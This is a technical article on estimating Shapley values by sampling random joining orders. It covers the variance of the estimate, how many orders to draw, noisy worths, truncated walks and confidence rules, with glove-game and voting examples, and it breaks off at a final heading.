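# Estimating Shapley values by sampling random orders: variance, number of samples, dropout and misreporting

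## The Shapley value as an average over joining orders

The Shapley value, published by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is a rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among those who produced them. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might share it. If members join a group one at a time, each can be credited with the change in the group's total proceeds when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of that member's credit over every possible joining order. Economists have applied the rule to airport landing charges, voting power and insurance, and computer scientists have applied it to the inputs and training data of machine-learning models. With more than a few dozen participants, there are too many orders to list, so people usually average over a random sample.

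### Players, coalitions and worth

The players are the n participants. A coalition is any subset of the players, and the grand coalition is the set of all players. The characteristic function v assigns each coalition S a worth, v(S), and the empty coalition has worth zero.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, took v(S) to be the amount that a coalition can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. For this one number to describe a coalition adequately, the players must measure their gains on the same scale and be able to transfer them freely to one another, which in practice means money. Outsiders must also be able to carry out their worst threats at little loss to themselves. Otherwise v(S) is too low, because it allows for threats that nobody would carry out. Shapley thought that many economic situations meet these conditions, at least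 roughly.

An order is a permutation of the players, read as the sequence in which they join. When player i joins, the players already present form a coalition P, and the worth rises (or falls) by v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P). That change is i's marginal contribution in that order. The Shapley value of player i, written φ_i, is the average over all n! orders:

φ_i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

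In a small example market, player A owns a left glove, and players B and C each own a right glove. A coalition is worth 1 if it holds a pair and 0 otherwise. The three players can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
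| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A arrives first in a third of the orders and completes a pair in the rest. B completes a pair only when the order is A, B, C. Shapley solved the game for any number of gloves on either side, and his table has the same values for this case, .667 for the lone owner and .167 for each of the other two. With eight right gloves and one left, the lone owner's value rises to .889 and each of the other eight owners gets .014.

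Under competitive pricing, the glove in oversupply would sell for nothing and A would take the whole dollar. The Shapley value gives B and C something because A needs at least one of them, and Shapley interpreted this as credit for the bargaining power of the larger side of the market. The credit is small unless the two sides are nearly equal in number.

Marginal contributions can take values other than 0 and 1, including negative ones. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, treat the input features of a regression as players. The worth of a set of features is R², the share of the variation in fresh data that a regression on those features accounts for. In their three-feature example, the full model has an R² of 0.92. Feature 1 adds 0.23 in three of the six orders, 0.81 in two, and 1.25 in the order where it follows feature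 3, which has a negative R² on its own. The average contributions of features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14, rather different from the contributions in any single order.

### The same average over coalitions

A player's marginal contribution depends on who is already there, and the sequence in which they came makes no difference. A adds 1 in the order B, C, A and 1 in the order C, B, A because A meets the same coalition both times. Illés (2022), in *Linearly representable games and pseudo-polynomial calculation of the Shapley value*, collects all the orders that share a set of predecessors and so arrives at the second standard formula:

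φ_i = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of players in S. The weight in the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the players before i are exactly the members of S. In such an order, the members of S come first, in any of |S|! arrangements, then i, then the remaining n − |S| − 1 players, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements. The product of these two counts is the number of such orders, and dividing it by n! gives the fraction.

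In the glove game, A can join the empty coalition (weight 1/3, contribution 0), B alone (weight 1/6, contribution 1), C alone (weight 1/6, contribution 1), or B and C together (weight 1/3, contribution 1). The weighted contributions sum to 2/3, as before.

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, also group the sum by coalition size. They average i's contributions to coalitions of each size from 0 to n − 1, then average those n figures. This gives the Shapley value because a random order is equally likely to put i in each of the n positions, and for each position, every coalition of the corresponding size is equally likely to come before i. B's averages for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1/2 and 0, so its Shapley value is 1/6.

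### The axioms

Averaging over orders may look like one arbitrary choice among many. The usual defence of it is a list of four requirements.

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of the grand coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games with the same players, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two.

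Shapley proved that exactly one rule meets all four axioms. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) restates this theorem. Some sources, such as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, list only three axioms because their efficiency axiom also covers null players.

Efficiency holds because, in any one order, the worth starts at zero and ends at v of the grand coalition, so the marginal contributions add up to that final worth. In the glove table, for example, every row sums to 1. Additivity is convenient but harder to defend as a matter of fairness. Rozemberczki and colleagues give the example of a classifier scored on two sets of data points, where each feature's value on the pooled data is the sum of its values on the two sets. One can replace both additivity and the null-player axiom with the requirement that a player's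 value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement also gives the Shapley value.

### Why exact calculation fails

We measure computation in evaluations, where one evaluation computes v for one coalition. The coalition formula has far fewer terms than the order formula, but the number of terms still doubles with each new player. The last column of the table assumes one second per evaluation.

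| Players | Orders (n!) | Coalitions (2ⁿ) | Time to evaluate every coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.05 million | 12 days |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 1.07 billion | 34 years |
| 50 | 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 million years |

The practical limit on the number of players depends on how much computation each evaluation takes. Maleki and colleagues put the limit at tens of players, and Bell and colleagues, who must fit a regression for each coalition, at around ten. In data valuation, a single evaluation can require training a model from scratch.

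An algorithm that can only query the worth of one coalition at a time cannot skip any coalition and still be exact. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues point out in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* that a small change in the worth of any single coalition alters every player's value. They also prove a stronger result for monotone games, where adding players never lowers the worth. Even in these games, no algorithm whose number of queries grows only polynomially in n can reliably tell whether a player's value is zero.

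Their proof changes the worth of one coalition among a great many. Suppose a game has 20 players, including player i, and a coalition is worth 1 if it has more than ten members, or exactly ten without i, and 0 otherwise. Player i then never adds anything. If we lower the worth of just one of the 92,378 ten-member coalitions without i to 0, player i adds 1 by joining it and is no longer a null player. An algorithm can detect this only by querying that coalition, and the number of coalitions it might have to check grows faster than any polynomial in the number of players.

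The theorem rules out exact answers and answers accurate to a given percentage, but not answers with a small absolute error. Player i's value in the altered game is 1/1,847,560, so an estimate of zero would be accurate to within 0.01.

The Shapley value can be hard to compute even when the rules of the game are fully known. In a weighted majority game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if it holds more than half of the total and 0 otherwise. A player's marginal contribution is 1 if their arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. A list of each player's votes describes the whole game, but *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) proves that computing its Shapley value is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

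A known counting problem can be turned into an election. Suppose four voters have weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fifth voter with weight 1 joins them. The total is 11, so a majority needs 6, and the fifth voter is decisive exactly when the voters already present hold 5. The coalitions {1, 4} and {2, 3} are the only ones that do. Each is the exact set of voters ahead of the fifth in 1/30 of the orders, so the fifth voter's Shapley value is 1/15. Anyone who can compute this value can therefore count the subsets of the original weights that add up to half their total, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that.

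### Games with a shortcut

In *Values of Large Games, VI*, Mann and Shapley (1962) calculated exact values for the United States Electoral College, a weighted majority game with 51 players. They had earlier estimated these values by random sampling, and the exact values showed the same systematic bias in favour of the larger states.

In a voting game, only a coalition's size and total weight matter, so one can count how many coalitions share each combination instead of checking them one by one. The amount of computation then grows with the values of the weights, and electoral votes are small whole numbers. This is consistent with the hardness proof, because the hard cases have weights that run to many digits. Illés extends this kind of calculation to every game in which a coalition's worth depends only on the sum of its members' weights. These include bankruptcy games, where creditors have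 claims on an estate too small to pay them all. The method does not extend to sharing the cost of the cheapest network that connects a set of users. Illés notes that the calculation for these games stays hard even if every coalition is worth 0 or 1.

Other games have enough structure to give a simple formula for the Shapley value. Deng and Papadimitriou consider cities that share the income from the highways connecting them, where a coalition earns the income of every road joining two of its members. Whichever of a road's two cities arrives second adds that road's income, and each arrives second in half of the orders. A city's Shapley value is therefore half the total income of the roads that connect to it.

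*A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) considers costs that depend only on a coalition's largest member, as the cost of a runway depends on the largest aircraft. Suppose three aircraft need runways costing 1, 2 and 4. All three share the first unit equally, the two larger aircraft share the second equally, and the largest pays for the last two alone. The charges are 1/3, 5/6 and 17/6. Additivity justifies this split, because the runway game is the sum of smaller games, one for each stretch of runway. Littlechild and Owen found that a rule already proposed for landing charges gives the Shapley value.

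Symmetry alone can be enough to determine the Shapley values. In Shapley's example, a landlord owns a field on which n − 1 identical peasants can work, and f(k) is the crop that k of them raise. A landlord who joins after k peasants adds f(k). Each k from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely in a random order, so the landlord's value is the plain average of f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1), and the peasants divide the rest equally. In an easier case from Bell and colleagues, a regression's features are uncorrelated in both the training and the test data, so each feature adds the same amount in every order and one order gives the exact answer.

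When v comes from a trained model or a simulation there is usually no such structure to exploit, and what remains is an estimate.

### How accurate an estimate has to be

Some users set payments with the Shapley value, for example in landing charges and the allocation of insurance risk, and researchers have proposed paying data owners this way. In these uses, every error in the estimate moves money from one player to another. If A's share in the glove game is estimated at 0.65 instead of 2/3, A loses less than two cents when the pair sells for a dollar, but would lose $500,000 if the same game divided $30 million.

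Estimates that are each off by less than a quarter of a unit will rank A and B correctly, because their values are half a unit apart. B and C have exactly the same value, so whichever ranks higher does so by chance, however many orders one samples.

When Shapley values are used to select features, the estimates only need to be accurate enough to show which features fall above the cut-off. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe analysts who rank a model's features by estimated value and keep or remove them accordingly. An analyst who keeps the best ten out of a hundred has to separate the tenth from the eleventh, but the order of the top nine doesn't matter. In the regression example from Bell and colleagues, an analyst might be deciding whether to drop feature 3, whose value is −0.14. An estimate within 0.1 of the true value has the correct sign, and dropping the feature is harmless because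 a model with the other two features has an R² of 0.92.

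## Running the sampler and where its error comes from

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all n! orders with an average over m orders drawn at random. It requires only a way to compute v for any coalition, whether from a formula, a simulation or a trained model.

1. Set a running total to zero for every player.
2. Draw an order at random, with all n! orders equally likely.
3. Start from the empty coalition and add the players one at a time in that order. After each arrival, evaluate the coalition, subtract the previous worth, and add the difference to the newcomer's total.
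4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m orders, then divide every total by m.

A walk is one pass along an order, and it produces one marginal contribution for each of the n players. We can therefore use the same m orders to estimate every player's Shapley value.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. A correct shuffle swaps the last player with one picked from all n positions, then the second-to-last with one picked from the first n − 1, and so on. A common mistake is to pick from all n positions every time. With three players, this gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences of picks, which can't be divided evenly among the six orders. In the glove game, if the faulty shuffle starts from A, B, C, it produces the order A, B, C with probability 4/27 and A, C, B with probability 5/27. B's estimate then converges to 4/27 and C's to 5/27, although both have a Shapley value of 1/6, and drawing more orders doesn't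 remove this bias.

### What a walk costs

A walk passes through n + 1 coalitions, from the empty one to the grand coalition. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that the worth of each coalition in between is used twice, first to compute the contribution of the player who has just joined and then that of the next player. This roughly halves the number of evaluations compared with computing each contribution separately. In their applications, nearly all the running time goes to evaluations rather than shuffling.

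The empty and grand coalitions are the same in every walk, so one can evaluate them once and store the results. The software library shapiq does this, which leaves n − 1 new evaluations per order and 2 + m(n − 1) in all. For 100 players and 1,000 orders, that is 99,002 evaluations instead of 200,000. Estimating a single player's value takes far fewer evaluations, because only the coalitions just before and just after that player's arrival matter.

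The method is much older than its use in machine learning. Mann and Shapley published estimates from random orders in 1960, in *Values of Large Games, IV*, a RAND memorandum on the Electoral College. Their exact calculation followed two years later. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and Tejada Cazorla (2009) studied the method as a statistical estimator for any cooperative game in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*. Rozemberczki and colleagues credit them with the general method, also called ApproShapley. If v can be computed in polynomial time, so can the estimate for any fixed number of orders.

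### Five orders of the glove game

Suppose the first five draws in the glove game are the ones below. The last column shows each player's average contribution so far.

| Order drawn | Worth after each arrival | Player who adds 1 | Estimates so far for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 1, 1 | B | 0, 1, 0 |
| B, A, C | 0, 1, 1 | A | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| C, A, B | 0, 1, 1 | A | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| A, C, B | 0, 1, 1 | C | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
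| B, C, A | 0, 0, 1 | A | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |

The exact values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A's estimate was 2/3 after three orders and then moved away. After five orders, every estimate in this game is a multiple of 1/5, so 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 are the closest possible estimates. Five random orders give this result about one time in six.

### Right on average and exact in total

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure is the Shapley value. Let X be player i's marginal contribution in one randomly drawn order. Each order has probability 1/n!, so the expected value of X is 1/n! times the sum of i's contributions over all orders, which is the definition of φ_i. The estimate is (X₁ + … + X_m)/m. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the estimate has expected value mφ_i/m = φ_i.

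The proof works for any m, even m = 1, where A's estimate is either 0 or 1 and never close to 2/3. It also doesn't require the orders to be independent, only that each one, taken alone, is uniformly random. One can therefore pair an order with its reverse without introducing bias.

The sum of the estimates is exact in every run. The contributions in any one order add up to v(N), where N is the grand coalition, so the players' averages over any number of orders do too. In the glove run, A's estimate is 1/15 too low and B's and C's are each 1/30 too high, so the errors sum to zero.

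A correct total is therefore no evidence that the estimates are accurate, since even the estimates after one order (0, 1 and 0) add up to 1. However, a wrong total means there is a mistake in the code.

The totals are also exact for each separate part of a game. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling orders in pairs, considers games whose worth is the sum of the worths of several disjoint groups. In every order, the contributions within a group add up to that group's worth. If one calculation covers two unconnected glove markets, sampling error can shift credit between traders in the same market but not from one market to the other.

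### The variance formula

How far a typical estimate lies from the Shapley value depends on how much the player's marginal contributions vary from order to order. Their variance, σ², is the average squared distance from φ_i over all n! orders. In the glove game, A contributes 0 in a third of the orders and 1 in the rest, so

σ² for A = 1/3 × (0 − 2/3)² + 2/3 × (1 − 2/3)² = 4/27 + 2/27 = 2/9

B contributes 1 in a sixth of the orders, which gives 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36, and C has the same variance.

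When the orders are independent, the variance of the sum of m contributions is mσ². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², so

variance of the estimate = σ²/m

The standard error of the estimate is σ/√m, the square root of its variance. After five orders it is 0.21 for A and 0.17 for B, so B's standard error is as large as B's value. After 500 orders, the standard errors are 0.021 and 0.017. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. For large m, the errors follow a bell curve, and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value.

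The formula for the standard error does not include the number of possible orders. A hundred players can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, and a sample of 10,000 orders covers almost none of them, but the standard error is still σ/100.

Ackölf and Sparks (2026) provide a check of the square-root rule in *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns*. Their players are seven databases of computed properties of materials. A coalition's worth is how well a search that consults its databases ranks seven families of compounds by a measured property. They ran the search for all 128 coalitions to get the exact Shapley values, then repeated permutation sampling 50 times with 21 orders and 50 times with 1,000. The median of the largest error among the seven databases was 0.0099 with 21 orders and 0.0014 with 1,000, a reduction by a factor of 7.1. The formula predicts √(1,000/21), or 6.9.

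With 21 orders, 16 of the 50 repeats gave at least one database the wrong sign. Two of the databases have values within about 0.005 of zero, so an error of 0.01 can make a helpful database look harmful. Ackölf and Sparks chose 21 because three orders per player is a common setting in data valuation. In a game this small, sampling 21 orders also requires more lookups than the exact calculation, 147 worths instead of 128. They recommend exact calculation for games with only a few players.

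σ is usually unknown, but one can estimate its square by adding up the squared distances of the sampled contributions from their average and dividing by m − 1. In the glove run, this gives standard errors of 0.24 for A and 0.20 for B, slightly above the true ones. The method fails when a player's important contributions are rare. C contributes 0 in each of the first three orders, so at that point its estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero.

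### How far games differ

Illés and Kerényi (2019), in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling*, tested samplers on eight games, five of them from Castro Cantalejo and colleagues. They list standard errors for one player in each game, and multiplying each by √m gives σ. The table shows six of the games. Its last column is σ divided by the Shapley value, which makes games in different units comparable.

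| Game | Players | The player's marginal contributions | Shapley value | σ | σ ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (worth is the number of members squared) | 100 | 1, 3, 5, …, 199, equally often | 100 | 57.7 | 0.58 |
| Pairs (worth is half the number of members, rounded down) | 100 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shoes (50 left and 50 right, worth is the number of pairs) | 100 | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
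| Weighted vote, player with 45 of 538 votes | 51 | 1 in about 9% of orders, otherwise 0 | 0.088 | 0.28 | 3.2 |
| Equal vote | 100 | 1 in 1% of orders, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.0995 | 9.9 |
| Spanning tree | 100 | 101, 1 or −99, each in about a third of orders | 2 | 81 | 40.5 |

In the spanning-tree game, 100 users sit in a ring around a supplier. A link between two neighbours costs 1 and a link to the supplier costs 101. The worth of a coalition is the cost of the cheapest network that connects all its members to the supplier.

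The cost a user adds depends almost entirely on how many of their two neighbours have already arrived. A user who comes before both neighbours needs a new link to the supplier, which adds 101. One who comes after one neighbour and before the other adds 1. One who comes after both usually joins two separate stretches of the ring. The network then needs two more cheap links but one fewer link to the supplier, so the cost changes by 1 + 1 − 101 = −99. The exception is the last user to arrive, who adds 1 because both neighbours already belong to the same stretch.

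Each of the three cases has a probability of one third, apart from the 1% of orders in which the user comes last. The average is only 2 because the large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With 250,000 orders, the standard error is still 0.16, or 8% of the value. In the square game, 500,000 orders bring the standard error below 0.1% of the value. The number of orders needed for a given percentage error grows with the square of the ratio of σ to the value, so the spanning-tree game needs about 4,900 times as many orders as the square game. In the spanning-tree game, an order and its reverse tend to have opposite errors, so sampling in reversed pairs cancels most of the error.

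The equal vote is difficult for another reason, which is that σ is about ten times each voter's value. A proposal passes once 51 of the 100 voters have joined, so the 51st to arrive adds 1 and everybody else adds 0. Every voter's value is therefore 0.01, while σ is about 0.1. In a sample of 100 orders, on average 37 voters are never decisive, so their estimates and their estimated standard errors are zero, as for C in the glove game. Voters who are decisive two or three times get estimates of two or three times their true value.

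Shapley values usually shrink as players join, so the same absolute error becomes more serious. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) study the value of a fixed data owner as others, drawn from a common population, join the game. If a coalition's worth depends smoothly on the make-up of its pooled data, the fixed owner's value typically shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, where n is the number of owners. Under that scaling, the value falls by a factor of 50 between 100 and 10,000 owners. An error of 0.001 that was negligible in the smaller game could be as large as the value itself in the larger one.

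If σ²/m is large, it can be reduced by sampling more orders or by lowering the variance, for instance with stratified sampling, which *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, 2017) added to the 2009 method. Neither approach corrects errors in v itself.

### When the worths are noisy

In the test games, v is a known rule. In data valuation, v(S) is usually the score of a model trained on the data of S, and that score also depends on the test set and the random start to the training. How much the resulting error matters depends on whether it changes from one evaluation to the next.

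Suppose first that the error in a coalition's measured worth is the same every time it is evaluated, because all evaluations use the same test set or the same imperfect formula for v. The sampler then converges to the Shapley values of a slightly wrong game. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) shows that if every coalition's worth is off by at most b, the total error is at most the sampling error plus 2b. Each marginal contribution is the difference between two worths, so it is off by at most 2b, and so is the average of these contributions. If a model's measured accuracy is up to one percentage point off, a player's value can be up to two points off, even with infinitely many orders. The players' values cannot all be two points too high at once, though, because the estimates still add up to the measured worth of the grand coalition minus that of the empty one, and this difference is at most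 two points off.

*Shapley Context Pruning* describes a way to choose which sentences of a long text to pass to a language model. A small neural network supplies v, so the worths are approximate. The paper compares the sampled Shapley values with leave-one-out scores, which measure only how much the worth falls when one sentence is removed from the full text. On average, leave-one-out found more of the relevant sentences than the Shapley sampler did until the sampler used about 400 orders. With few orders, a noisy Shapley estimate can be less useful than a cruder score computed without sampling.

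Noise that is redrawn at each evaluation is easier to deal with, because sampling more orders reduces it along with the sampling variance. If each evaluation adds an independent random error with variance τ², a marginal contribution contains two such errors, and the variance of the estimate rises from σ²/m to about (σ² + 2τ²)/m. When τ is as large as σ, the same accuracy requires three times as many orders.

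Stored worths are an exception, because their noise is drawn once and reused. If the stored worth of the grand coalition is too high, the last player in each order is credited with the whole error. Each player comes last in 1/n of the orders, so every estimate is too high by 1/n of the error, which rarely matters.

The data can also be random. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, consider hospitals that each hold a million patient records but release only a random batch of 500 per request. Each set of batches defines a game of its own, with its own exact Shapley values, so a hospital's value varies from one set to the next. Call the variance of these exact values V. If one draws G sets of batches and samples m orders for each, then

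variance of the overall average = (V + σ²/m)/G

where σ² is now the average over the different games. Drawing more orders shrinks only the second term in the bracket.

Jia and Pei measured both effects on a dataset of 4,898 white wines. They divided the training wines among ten players by alcohol content and valued each player's data by how well a regression fitted to it predicts the quality ratings of other wines.

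| Sets of data drawn | Orders per set | Walks in all | Variance of the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Using ten times as many orders on the same number of data sets, for a total of 10,000 walks, lowered the variance by 38%, while spreading 10,000 walks over ten times as many data sets lowered it by 89%. These measurements are rather noisy, and the difference was much smaller on an artificial data set, where most of the variance came from the orders.

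Fresh records may be expensive, so Jia and Pei also tried having each player supply one pool of 250 wines and drawing all later data sets from these pools. Drawing more data sets doesn't reduce the error that comes from the pools themselves. With 1,000 orders per data set, the variance stayed at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ when the number of data sets rose from 50 to 200. Reusing records can still be worthwhile when access to them is limited. Under a limit of 2,500 wines in all, using only fresh records allowed just four independent data sets, and the variance was about ten times as high as with pools.

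### Walks cut short

Noise in v also makes it possible to skip some evaluations. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, value individual training examples, so a single walk may involve training a model a thousand times. Late in a walk, one more example hardly changes the model's score, so their algorithm, truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, stops once the score is within a set tolerance of the score of a model trained on the full data. It assigns zero contribution to the examples not yet added. They set the tolerance by resampling the test set to see how much the same model's score varies, since differences smaller than that are mostly noise.

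Truncation introduces no error in some games. In the equal vote, for example, the worth reaches 1 when the 51st voter joins, so the remaining 49 add nothing. In other games, truncation biases the estimates because it replaces some nonzero contributions with zeros.

The bias has a simple bound if adding players never lowers the worth. The contributions after the cut are then all zero or positive, and in each walk they add up to less than the tolerance. Each player's expected estimate is therefore at or below the true value, and the expected shortfalls of all players add up to less than the tolerance. The shortfall can differ between players. For example, a player who adds something only when everybody else is already present, and then adds less than the tolerance, would get an estimate of zero because the walk always stops before counting that contribution.

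Ghorbani and Zou tested truncation on artificial data. With 4 to 14 training examples, few enough to compute exact values, the correlation between the exact and estimated values was at least 0.98. In larger sets, they walked only the first quarter of each order, and the resulting ranking of examples had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with the ranking from full walks. That may be enough to find mislabelled examples near the bottom of the ranking, but it would be a poor basis for payments.

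*Computing the Relative Value of Spatio-Temporal Data* (2020), which values data for predicting demand in Chicago, stops each walk once it reaches 95% of the full worth. This cut the running time by a factor of 16 but doubled the percentage error. Truncation was the better choice there, because drawing a sixteenth as many orders would have saved the same time but quadrupled the sampling error.

It was a bad choice for the seven materials databases. Ackölf and Sparks repeated their test with tolerances of 1%, 5% and 25% of the gain from using all seven.

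| Tolerance | Median largest error, 21 orders | Median largest error, 1,000 orders | Worths looked up, 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full walks) | 0.0099 | 0.0014 | 7,000 |
| 1% | 0.0126 | 0.0039 | 6,425 |
| 5% | 0.0120 | 0.0048 | 6,283 |
| 25% | 0.0156 | 0.0089 | 5,323 |

At 21 orders, sampling error dominates and truncation makes only a modest difference. At 1,000 orders, most of the sampling error is gone but the bias from truncation remains. The total gain is about 0.042, so a tolerance of 1% is about 0.0004, but the typical largest error is nine times that. The bound fails because adding a database can lower the worth in this game. The best three databases rank the compounds better than all seven together, so the worth can rise above its final level during a walk and fall back later. A walk that stops as the worth passes the final level misses the rest of the rise and the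 later fall.

With a tolerance of 25%, truncation saved 24% of the lookups, and the largest error was 0.0089. Running full walks on 760 orders instead of 1,000 would have saved the same share of lookups, with a largest error of about 0.0016 by the square-root rule.

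## How many orders to sample and when to stop

The standard error σ/√m gives the typical error of an estimate from m orders. To choose m before a run, one sets an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the accepted chance that the error exceeds ε, and then finds an m that meets both. Three rules for choosing m are in common use, and each requires different knowledge about the player's marginal contributions.

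### Three rules for one player

The normal approximation assumes that the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ/√m. Such an error exceeds 1.96 standard deviations 5% of the time, so δ = 0.05 requires 1.96σ/√m ≤ ε, or

m ≥ 3.84σ²/ε²

For δ = 0.01, the multiplier rises from 3.84 to 6.63.

Chebyshev's inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. The average squared error is σ²/m. If the error reaches ε with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least pε² to that average, so p is at most σ²/(mε²). Keeping this at or below δ requires

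m ≥ σ²/(δε²)

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range R, the difference between the player's largest and smallest possible marginal contributions, instead of the variance. Let X be the contribution in a random order, φ the Shapley value and λ any positive number. Hoeffding proved that the expected value of exp(λ(X − φ)) is at most exp(λ²R²/8). Over m independent orders these expected values multiply, giving at most exp(mλ²R²/8). If the estimate is too high by ε or more, the product of the m exponentials is at least exp(λmε). The probability of this is therefore at most exp(mλ²R²/8 − λmε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε/R², where it equals exp(−2mε²/R²). Doubling this to include estimates that are too low, and keeping the result at or below δ, gives

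m ≥ R² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

Maleki and colleagues derived the Chebyshev and Hoeffding sample counts for Shapley values in any game. The table applies all three rules to player A in the glove game, with ε = δ = 0.05, σ² = 2/9 and R = 1. Since A's contributions are all 0 or 1, we can also calculate the actual probability that the error exceeds 0.05 at each count.

| Rule | What one must know | Orders for player A | Actual chance of a larger error |
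|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | σ², and that m is large enough | 342 | about 4.5% |
| Hoeffding | R | 738 | about 0.4% |
| Chebyshev | σ² | 1,778 | under 0.01% |

Chebyshev's count grows in proportion to 1/δ, so it becomes very large when failures must be rare. With δ = 0.001, it rises to 88,889 orders, compared with 1,521 for Hoeffding's. Chebyshev can require fewer orders than Hoeffding when σ is small compared with R. At δ = 0.05, for a player whose contributions are 0 or 1, it does so if the 1s occur in less than about 10% of orders.

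That comparison requires σ², which one rarely knows. But σ² cannot exceed R²/4, so one can use R²/4 as the worst case in Chebyshev's formula. Saavedra-Nieves (2022), in *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, notes that Hoeffding's count is then smaller whenever δ is 0.23 or less. For A, the worst-case Chebyshev count is 2,000.

The range, R, is easier to find. If a model's accuracy lies between 0 and 1 and more data can make it worse, a marginal contribution can be anything from −1 to 1. R is then 2 rather than 1, which raises Hoeffding's count from 738 to 2,952. The count is proportional to the square of R, so halving R cuts the number of orders to a quarter. Ando and Takase (2020), in *Monte Carlo Algorithm for Calculating the Shapley Values*, derive narrower limits on marginal costs in spanning-tree games and so reduce the number of orders required.

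A short pilot run can also provide an estimate of σ². The five glove orders in the previous section give a sample variance of 0.3 for A. With that estimate, the normal approximation requires 461 orders, about a third more than with the true variance. A pilot of three orders in which C never adds anything would give a sample variance of zero, wrongly suggesting that C needs no further sampling.

### When the normal approximation fails

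Castro Cantalejo and colleagues used the normal approximation for their error bound in 2009. Maleki and colleagues objected that the approximation is exact only in the limit as m grows to infinity. For a finite m, the distribution of the error differs from the normal distribution by an amount that depends on how the marginal contributions are distributed, which could be anything in a general game. Without knowing the distribution of the marginal contributions, one can't say how far the real failure probability is from δ.

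In the equal vote among 100 voters, we know the distribution, so we can measure the discrepancy. After 100 orders, about 37% of the 95% intervals have zero width and miss the true value of 0.01, because the voter was never decisive in the sample. After 1,000 orders, about 7% of the intervals miss it, close to the nominal 5%. The objection therefore matters most when a player's important contributions are rare and the sample contains only a handful of them.

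The 2025 paper *Shapley Values* proves asymptotic normality for samplers that use orders in reversed pairs, and for another family that samples coalitions. In an example with four players, it compares the predicted standard deviations with those from 1,000 repeated runs and finds close agreement at a sample size of only 256. This is good evidence that the approximation works for the coalition samplers, whose variance formula is exact only in the limit. It is weaker evidence for permutation sampling, where the variance formula is exact at every m. Only the shape of the error distribution is approximate there, and comparing standard deviations doesn't test the shape.

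Hoeffding's rule, by contrast, usually prescribes more orders than necessary. In *Approximating power indices*, Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) tested it on random weighted voting games with 10 to 13 players, running each game 10,000 times. In a game with 11 players and δ = 0.05, the error exceeded the tolerance in about 0.005% of estimates. They then reduced the number of orders and found that about a fifth of the prescribed number was usually enough. The normal approximation gives roughly the same result. With 12 players, the average Shapley value is 1/12, which gives a variance of 0.076, well below the worst case of 0.25 that Hoeffding's rule assumes. At δ = 0.05, the normal approximation therefore requires 16% as many orders as Hoeffding's rule.

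The normal approximation is usually adequate for a rough picture of which players matter, once the sample includes a few dozen contributions of every important kind from each player. If a contract or regulator requires a guarantee, Hoeffding's rule is safer, but it typically requires two to six times as many sampled orders.

### Covering every player at once

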